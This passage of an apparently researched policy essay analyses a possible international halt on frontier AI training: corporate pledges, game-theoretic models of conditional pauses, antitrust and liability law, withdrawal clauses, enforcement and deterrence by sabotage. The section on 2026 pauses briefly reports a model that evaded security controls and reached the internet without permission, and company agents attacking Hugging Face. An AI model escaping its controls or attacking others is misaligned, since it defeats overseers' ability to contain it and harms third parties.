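On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, matched that commitment the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, endorsed the proposal. But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public,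 according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so withholding capabilities would not halt development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

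The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted by Nautilus, notes that it also sets no consequences for a breach. Its audits could still help in a later halt, because some of the records and procedures inspectors needed would already exist.

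Companies did stop some work, but each company alone decided when its pause could end. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It later released Astra, although Rodriguez reports that the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them evaded security controls and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow an incident. It covers only the main training run of the next model, and smaller-scale research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

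By early December, the autumn's commitments had produced modest results. Outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. It does not say what would happen to a company that exceeded them, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate the proposed measure of intelligence in different ways.

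### Conditional pledges

The pauses of 2026 were unilateral: each company stopped without requiring anyone else to. A conditional pledge ("we stop if the others stop") protects a company from falling behind, but something has to trigger it.

Suppose that companies A, B and C decide each month whether to train new models. A company that keeps training gets 0. A company that stops loses 5 for each rival still training. The three fear an accident to different degrees, so A values its own stop at 12, B at 7 and C at 2. The table shows what each gets by stopping.

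| | Both rivals train | One rival trains | Neither rival trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| B | −3 | 2 | 7 |
| C | −8 | −3 | 2 |

A stops regardless of what the others do. B can pledge to stop if one rival does, and C can pledge to stop if both rivals do. B then stops in the second month because A has stopped, and C stops in the third because A and B both have. But if A resumes training, C's condition is no longer met, so C resumes too. B then resumes because neither rival is still stopped.

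Now suppose A values its stop at only 9. It would lose 1 by stopping alone, so it too will stop only if a rival does. All three then wait for another to stop first, and training continues even though each would gain if all three stopped. When a company replaces an unconditional promise with a conditional one, as Anthropic did in February, many other companies may therefore show less restraint too.

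The three could avoid the deadlock by signing a joint pledge that binds them only once all have signed, like a treaty with a minimum participation clause. Alternatively, A could stop for one month, losing 1, and resume if nobody followed. If B followed, and then C, A would gain 4 in the second month and 9 in the third. Over three months, the attempt would be worthwhile if A thought it had more than a 1 in 13 chance of starting this sequence. A pause of a few weeks could work this way, but only if rivals had pledged to respond to it.

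A fourth company that never stops would ruin the arrangement, even with A back at 12. C would always have a rival in training, so it would lose at least 3 by stopping. B would then have two rivals in training and A would have three, so each of them would also lose 3 by stopping. Pledges among American companies are therefore a poor substitute for an agreement that includes China.

The example also leaves out the reward for being the only company still training. If that reward were worth more than 2, C would break its pledge as soon as the other two had stopped. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, suggests one way to punish such behaviour. A go-between arranges for companies to share computing power and data, charges a fee that pays for safety research, and excludes any company that makes deals behind its back. Suppose a company gains 10 from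 a deal each year and pays a fee of 2. If it avoids the fee once, it saves 2 but loses a net gain of 8 in every later year, so exclusion deters a company that cares at least moderately about the future. It would not deter a company that expected to win the race within months and need no further deals. The sharing would also speed up AI development, so the fee has to pay for safety work.

### Competition law

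American law allows any company to delay its own products, but an agreement among competitors to slow down together could break the Sherman Act of 1890. The act forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can claim three times their losses. A good motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids led to unsafe construction, but the court left it to Congress to decide whether competition in a particular field was too dangerous.

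On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the employees' statement from July and the executives' public replies to Amodei. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement. A signed pledge to stop if the others stopped would be much stronger evidence, so companies that followed the advice in the last few pages could expect to be sued.

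There is a good reason for the law. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. If courts accepted every claim of public benefit, companies could hide such arrangements more easily.

OpenAI asked Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Altman said that companies need not wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence in their safety (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). But by October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors (Koenig, 2026,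 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The Defense Production Act already provides a narrower route. Under it, the president can approve agreements between competitors for national defence, which gives the companies involved a legal defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI would qualify, and a president who calls the danger a hoax is unlikely to approve one.

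A halt written into national law would largely avoid conflict with competition law, because each company would be obeying a limit set by the legislature. Competition law is therefore an obstacle mainly to private pacts that might help lead to a treaty.

### Licences and liability

The simplest way for a government to keep companies inside a halt is to make their remaining business depend on compliance. Companies could go on selling existing models, but they would need a licence to do so and permission to buy chips, and a regulator could withdraw both if they broke the rules. This system would require inspectors and paperwork. It would also protect the companies that already have the best models, since a newcomer could not legally train anything better. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation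 for their own benefit. The government could limit the benefit to these companies by charging for licences or capping prices.

Licences can also fail because revoking one would do too much damage. A regulator would hesitate to switch off models that hospitals, banks and ministries depended on. In 2002 a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and American prosecutors later became more reluctant to bring charges that might destroy a large company. A government could instead put an offending company under an administrator, who would keep its existing models running but stop its research.

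Inspectors on site are not enough if nobody acts on what they find. Amodei takes his idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

Liability, a company's duty to pay for harm it causes, is cheaper to administer because the people harmed bring the cases. A legal charity sued OpenAI in September over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei wants existing liability rules to stay in force alongside new regulation, so that a company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had complied.

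No company can pay for more harm than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion considers a training run that would earn it $50 billion but carries a 1 percent risk of doing $30 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $300 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $15 billion, or 1 percent of its value, so it goes ahead. If the run caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. During a halt, companies should therefore be fined for the forbidden run itself, whether or not it harms anyone. If inspectors caught half of such runs, a fine of more than $100 billion would outweigh the $50 billion gain. The company's directors would also need to face prison, because a fine would take little from the owners of a nearly bankrupt company.

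### Researchers who leave

People are harder to keep inside a halt than chips. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, helped the country build its nuclear bomb, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

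Under the MIRI draft, parties would make it illegal for their people and companies to assist prohibited research anywhere in the world. Article VIII covers funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and supplying equipment, so a researcher who moved to a country that hadn't joined to do this work would still be breaking the law at home. MIRI's team also wants governments to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries.

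An American rule from October 2022 shows that such a ban can work quickly. It barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But the rule did not apply to engineers of other nationalities, and someone willing to settle permanently in a holdout state could ignore it. If all members of a halt adopted the same rule, it would cover more people, though members still could not force a holdout state to hand anyone over.

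The ban on publishing is probably the hardest part to defend in a democracy. In 1979 the American government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Restrictions on AI papers would face the same legal and practical problems and would also hinder some harmless research.

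No set of rules will stop every researcher from leaving. If each of 500 critical researchers had a 1 percent chance of moving to a holdout in a given year, five would leave in an average year, and the chance that none did would be below 1 percent. The realistic aim is to keep the number small and prevent those who do leave from getting the chips they would need.

Some researchers would be less likely to leave if they had other work. MIRI's team proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would also raise how much a holdout had to offer them. Paying all 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, which is small compared with the payments between states considered earlier. But for the same amount, a holdout could offer $100 million each to the fifty people it wanted most. Meta reportedly made offers that large in 2025.

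After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments and Japan paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research through a centre in Moscow. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a study published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but the result suggests that grants help.

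AI developers can move into safety research quite easily. During its delay, Anthropic transferred dozens of engineers from improving its models to work on safety and security, and it is moving more than 100 other employees. The overlap between the two kinds of work creates a risk, since a discovery about how to control models may also help make them more capable. Kapelko finds that if too much safety funding advances capabilities instead, spending more increases the danger. Funders would need to choose projects carefully and check the results.

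Employees who stay may learn of violations, and protecting those who report them costs governments little. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers asylum as well as legal protection. But much of an AI employee's wealth may be in company shares, which a report could make worthless. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Governments could ban such terms and reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. Even 1 percent of a $100 billion fine would be $1 billion, which is more than most employees' shares are worth but also enough to attract false accusations.

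### Paying for stranded data centres

A halt would reduce the value of data centres that companies had built for training. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost roughly $3.1 billion. Their owner could still use them to run existing models, so they would keep some of their value. If they earned 40 percent less, fair compensation for a new cluster would be about $1.25 billion. For a three-year-old cluster with a working life of five years, it would be about $500 million.

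Compensating companies would weaken their political and legal case against the halt. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations early, and after years of litigation it agreed in 2021 to pay four electricity companies about €2.4 billion. An AI halt could cost far more, and taxpayers might resent paying some of the world's richest companies for a risk those companies had chosen to take. Companies that expected compensation might also build more data centres before the halt began. Negotiators could prevent this by announcing early that nothing built after a certain date would qualify.

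Even generous compensation for chips and buildings would not cover the profits investors expected from superintelligence, so shareholders would still have reason to push to end the halt. Governments should therefore pay in yearly instalments that stop if a company breaks the rules or its country withdraws.

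## Responding to violations and withdrawals

If a halt lasts for years, a member will probably withdraw or be caught cheating. The others will then have to establish what happened, keep the defector from getting ahead, and persuade one another to stay. They may have only weeks to do this.

### Settling the facts

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party and the Executive Council. The suspected party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a ruling and a challenge inspection. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI moves faster, and they think even five may be too long.

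Waiting until the fifth day for an explanation and the sixth for an inspection is too long at the largest data centres. The 12-day training run on 100,000 H100 chips described earlier would be half done by then. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need four months for the same run, which leaves plenty of time. Inspectors at the biggest sites therefore need the authority to have chips switched off at the first serious doubt and to argue about it afterwards. A mistaken shutdown would interrupt some services for a few days, which seems tolerable.

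The Council is a bigger problem because, as with challenge inspections, either founder could block a ruling against itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had the same weakness. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. Five years of meetings produced neither an agreed finding nor a return to compliance, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. A halt agreement could avoid part of this problem if the technical body published its findings, so that other members could act on them even when the Council was deadlocked.

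### Penalties that rise in steps

Once the Council has found a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", the draft's term for sabotage and force.

Penalties should rise with the size of the violation, because a state that already faces the maximum penalty has no reason to stop. Suppose a run slightly above the ceiling is worth 1 to a state and a run of 10²⁶ operations is worth 6. If the penalty for every violation is 5, the state will skip the small run and do the large one. Penalties of 2 for the small run and 10 for the large one deter both. A penalty of 10 for every violation would also work in theory, but few governments would believe that the others would impose it for a minor excess.

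Penalties also differ in how much they hurt the members that impose them. Keeping a violator's deposit or cutting off its access to the coalition's computing does almost no harm to the other members, while an embargo hurts both sides. Members should therefore start with the penalties that hurt them least when there is time. Unfortunately, these work best on states that depend on the coalition for their chips, and the most dangerous violators would have their own.

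### Why members might let a violation pass

Members of a halt are tempted to free-ride on punishing a violator, just as the violator free-rides on the halt. Suppose there are ten members besides the violator, and each can impose an embargo that costs it 2 and raises the chance that the violator stops by 4 percentage points. If stopping the violation is worth 30 to every member, ten embargoes are worth 12 to each of them. But a single embargo is worth only 1.2 to the member that imposes it, which is less than the cost of 2, so each would rather leave the job to the others. A large trading power whose embargo cost the same but raised the chance by 20 points would gain 6 and act alone, so the threat of embargoes depends mostly on a few big economies.

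Even members that begin to punish a violator might soon settle. Barrett argues that governments would rather renegotiate than carry out a penalty that also hurts them, and this is especially troublesome here because a violator can offer to stop. Accepting the offer is sensible if the violator gives up what it has gained. It can hand over its chips, but nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy of a model that fits on a portable drive. Some of the penalty therefore has to continue after the violation ends, or the violator will be better off for having broken the agreement.

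Members can make violations harder to forgive by having penalties begin automatically. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this through a procedure called snapback. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously in breach, the earlier United Nations sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a country that wanted to protect Iran could not use its veto to block the sanctions. But an automatic penalty still needs someone to start it and others willing to apply it. Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019, after the United States left, but Britain, France and Germany did not use snapback until August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

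In a halt agreement, the same device would impose a penalty whenever the technical body found a violation, unless both founders voted to waive it. An American violation would then bring a penalty even if Washington objected. China would still have to decide whether to enforce it, knowing that the United States could retaliate.

### Keeping the others in

A defector's head start is the time it works before the others respond, plus the time they need to restart. If members discover a secret project after one month and need two months to restart their own laboratories, the violator is three months ahead. A state that withdraws openly on four months' notice gains no head start, since the others can be ready two months before it leaves. Members can shorten the restart by keeping teams and data in order, though a laboratory that is ready to resume at any moment also makes its rivals nervous.

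International law makes it fairly easy for one violation to free every other party from a treaty's obligations. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, any party may suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example. One forbidden training run could therefore give every other member legal grounds to suspend the agreement. A treaty's own terms override this article, so the drafters could require members to try the agreed penalties before suspending anything.

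The agreement could also let members respond in proportion. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons, with a clause that let them go higher if an outsider did. When Japan would not say what it was building, they raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938 and kept the treaty's other rules until war broke out the following year. Members of an AI halt could similarly raise the training ceiling only as far as the defector had gone. This would be better than an unlimited race, but members might still follow the defector past the point where AI becomes uncontrollable.

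### Two sets of exit terms

Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the other parties ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. All its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines must be moved out of its territory to a place the Council approves, or made permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it is still subject to protective action if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties.

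Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal and no disarmament. He imagines that an outsider well behind the members gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The members must be free to respond by the time it is finished, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took four months to build. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 agreements, and four months falls at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so roughly a quarter of them allow a faster exit.

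| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | None |
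| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Extraordinary events; leaver gives up its chips |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | One party's exit ends the treaty for all |

The two proposals guard against opposite dangers. Finke's notice period is a maximum, since a longer one would keep members bound while an outsider caught up. The MIRI draft's 12 months give the remaining members time to disarm a departing one that may itself be the danger. The proposals conflict less than they seem to, because Finke's reasoning would also allow a year's notice if outsiders needed that long, and he notes that the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months. He also assumes that members cannot reliably stop outsiders from getting chips. If no outsider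 had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would include no withdrawal clause at all.

Disarmament might not need a year either. Disabling chips that are already registered should take no longer than the 120 days new members have to declare and move theirs. Withdrawal, including disabling the chips, could therefore conceivably take four months, although lithography machines, which fill dozens of shipping containers, would have to be disabled on site.

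The disarmament rule makes leaving pointless for a small country, but it is less credible for the founders. An American president who wanted to leave in order to race would hardly spend a year dismantling most of the world's known AI computing power first, and would do better to break the treaty without notice. The rule therefore mainly changes how a superpower leaves, and the other members lose the warning that a notice period would have given them.

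### Easy exit or hard exit

An exit clause works as insurance for a state that is considering joining, and a long notice period protects it against sudden opportunism by other members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory behind this. Suppose a government expects to gain 3 if membership goes well but sees a 20 percent chance that it will go wrong, perhaps because an outsider is catching up. If the government can never leave, it would lose 15 in that case, so membership has an expected value of −0.6 and it stays out. If it can leave and lose only 4, the expected value rises to 1.6 and it joins.

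The same 20 percent chance of withdrawal means a rival can be only 80 percent sure of its partner. That is too low in the assurance game where being left behind is a disaster, because the rival needs to be five sixths sure, or about 83 percent. With enough warning, it could respond before it fell behind. If that raised its payoff for being left behind from −4 to 0, it would need only 50 percent confidence. Notice can therefore make an agreement both attractive to join and safe to rely on, provided the leaver gives it. Existing treaties fit this reasoning. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports Koremenos's finding that agreements with enforcement problems are more likely to have longer notice periods.

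A waiting period before members may give notice of withdrawal can outlast a government. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but members could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal then took another year. The exit became official on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election, and his successor brought the country back 107 days later. The three-year bar had long expired by January 2025, so it did not delay the second American exit, which took effect a year later.

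National law can also slow an exit. As Helfer recounts, a South African court ruled in 2017 that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice. A state may generally revoke a notice at any time before it takes effect, so states can use the notice period to negotiate. In 2023 the US Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of Congress or two thirds of the Senate. A similar law for an AI halt would make American membership more credible without removing the country's right to leave.

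### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, after the collapse of the deal that had frozen its plutonium programme, it announced its immediate withdrawal, claiming that only one day of the old notice remained. It blamed American hostility and an International Atomic Energy Agency resolution. According to Finke, no other state has used the treaty's withdrawal clause, and many members still don't recognise that North Korea has left.

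When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other members did very little at first. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, three years and nine months after the announcement, when North Korea had already tested a nuclear weapon. The sanctions then grew much stricter, but Scher and colleagues concede that they did not stop the programme. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

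Two features of this case are relevant to AI. North Korea kept the reactor and laboratories it had operated as a member, which Article XV is meant to prevent. The slow response also gave it years to build a weapon, which made any later use of force far more dangerous. However, its exit did not lead to a wave of withdrawals. Japan and South Korea had the strongest reasons to follow and the skill to do so, but American security guarantees helped keep them in.

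### The Mine Ban Treaty

The largest recent group of exits is from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids anti-personnel landmines. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*), and in April Finland's prime minister also recommended leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

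All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty. They cited the increased military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Poland argued in its notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) that staying in would put it at "a grave disadvantage" because hostile states could exploit its restraint. Human Rights Watch objected in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals put civilians at risk unnecessarily.

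It is hard to tell how much the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty influenced one another. They faced the same threat and consulted one another, so they might have left even without each other's example. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay. There are some signs of a wider effect, though. Lithuania had left the ban on cluster munitions twelve days before the joint statement, and Poland was considering the same step. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave during a war. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

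The remaining members expressed "regret" and rejected Ukraine's suspension, but Abramson mentions no penalties. More than 160 states are still in the treaty, and two joined in 2025. The treaty can survive withdrawals because a mine in Poland does not endanger Brazil. A halt on AI could not survive the loss of a capable member so easily. A government that sees a rival outside the halt getting stronger could also make Poland's argument for leaving almost word for word.

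### How often states leave

States often withdraw from treaties. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, or about 48 a year, with peaks during upheavals such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. States leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands are among the countries that leave most often, yet they are also among the most committed to international cooperation, so a state that leaves one treaty is not necessarily hostile to treaties in general.

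Many withdrawals are also bargaining moves. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) study 488 departures since 1914 and conclude that withdrawals are often strategic, damaging and temporary, and that states frequently seek changes to the institution. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977, complaining that it had become too political, and returned in 1980. States tend to leave when their interests have diverged from those of other members or when others have already left. Nationalism has historically explained rather little about why they leave.

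A single departure rarely destroys an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that the exit of founding members can hasten its end, while the exit of economically powerful states seems to help it survive, often because it reforms or the state comes back. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that the danger also grows when several members leave at about the same time. In a halt, the United States and China would be both founders and economically powerful, so the first finding suggests that either one's exit would endanger the agreement and the second suggests the opposite. An organisation can wait three years for a powerful member to return, but a halt cannot wait that long if the member is building superintelligence in the meantime.

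### Sabotage and military force

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any party take protective action on "credible evidence" that a state, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must publicly state its target and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and a founding power could block a ruling against its own attack.

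Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a threat deters better when everyone knows exactly what would trigger it. The plan for a coalition of middle powers would similarly treat the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could invoke self-defence in extreme cases.

That claim is weak under the law as most governments understand it. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but a data centre that might produce a dangerous system next year does not fit that description well. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from later building a nuclear bomb, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. States can perhaps consent in advance to intervention on their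 own territory, as members of the African Union did for cases of genocide and war crimes, but a treaty cannot bind a state that never joined or has withdrawn. The founders could seek a Security Council resolution authorising force, which would be legally much safer, but Russia, Britain or France could veto it.

Such attacks have had mixed results even when they hit their targets. Scher and colleagues list the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months. The inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for four years. After the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors, who could then no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. Iraq set up a larger, secret programme after the Israeli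 attack of 1981. An attack can delay a programme, but it may also leave the members less able to monitor what the target does next.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The hardest case for a halt is a violation by the United States or China, which both have them. The main argument that force could work in that case is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper forecasts that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, and that this threat can deter them all from trying. It calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

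In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument for deterrence into three claims, assuming the United States leads in AI development. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed the American project by at least six months at about 60 percent. Given both, he estimates about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives a 25 percent chance that the threat of attack works. They are one analyst's judgements, and the result would be 51 percent if each were 80 percent, or 13 percent if each were 50 percent.

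The possible attacks escalate from hacking and cutting cables to assassinating researchers, then to missile strikes, and finally to a nuclear explosion high above the country that would destroy electronics across much of it. Delaney considers each step much less likely than the one before. The early steps might not be enough, since a determined power could move its chips underground or spread training over many sites. The later steps could start a nuclear war, and fear of escalation has so far prevented any major direct conflict between nuclear-armed rivals.

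Delaney also points out that there is no clear line at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A rival could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give an obvious reason to strike. An agreed ceiling would supply such a line, but few would believe that China would bomb Texas over a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A halt would help more because China would also be holding back, which Delaney thinks would make it easier for the United States to back down.

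Whether an attack is worth the risk depends heavily on the target. Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and that a strike would have a 60 percent chance of stopping it. The strike would lower the chance of extinction by 6 percentage points. If it also carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, it would add nearly as much risk of catastrophe as it removed, though a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. Against a state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, the chance of nuclear war might be far below 1 percent, and the case for striking would be much stronger. Force is therefore a plausible last resort against a small violator but a very doubtful one against either founder.

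Delaney lists some steps that would make sabotage less likely to lead to war. Governments could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also forgo the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could disable a project without missiles. But a data centre that is easy to sabotage is probably also easy to steal from, and a stolen model would help the next violator.

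Scher and colleagues mention alternatives to an attack that their draft does not include. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently shut them down. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running, or the most important clusters could stand in third countries that would seize them if their owner left the agreement. A switch would be quicker and far less bloody than a bomb, so a government would be more likely to use it, but this is also a reason to object to it. In a crisis over Taiwan, either side could be tempted to switch off the other's hospitals, banks and army logistics along with its research, so neither is likely to accept a switch unless it controls only chips that the country could manage without.

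## Revising, renewing and ending the halt

A halt can become unstable even if every member had reason to keep it at the start and nobody has broken a rule. Researchers learn to train a given model with less computing power, new governments take office, and the benefits that members forgo add up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) lists further political threats: economies that depend more on AI, more powerful AI companies, and fewer states that follow either the United States or China.

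Progress on safety would also make the halt harder to maintain. In the earlier calculation for a frozen balance of power, a state that broke the halt and met no response could expect a payoff of 0.55 when *C* was 2 and racing carried a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If safety research cut that risk to 5 percent, the expected payoff would rise to 0.85. A state that valued its present position at 0.75 would then prefer to leave.

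MIRI observes that coalitions last only as long as the threat that created them. One of its examples is the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, rivals who joined forces against Japan and returned to full civil war within a year of its surrender. MIRI therefore wants members to plan for the end of the halt while it is still in force, as the Allies planned the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944.

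### How fast the computing requirement falls

Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given run falls threefold each year. A run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need about 4 × 10²³ after five years, which is below the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that could go unregistered under the draft, would take about 200 years to complete the run today but only about ten months after five years. After a little over seven years, a single H100 could complete it within a year.

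Better chips add to the problem. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with better algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $110,000 after five years, and many more states could afford to defect.

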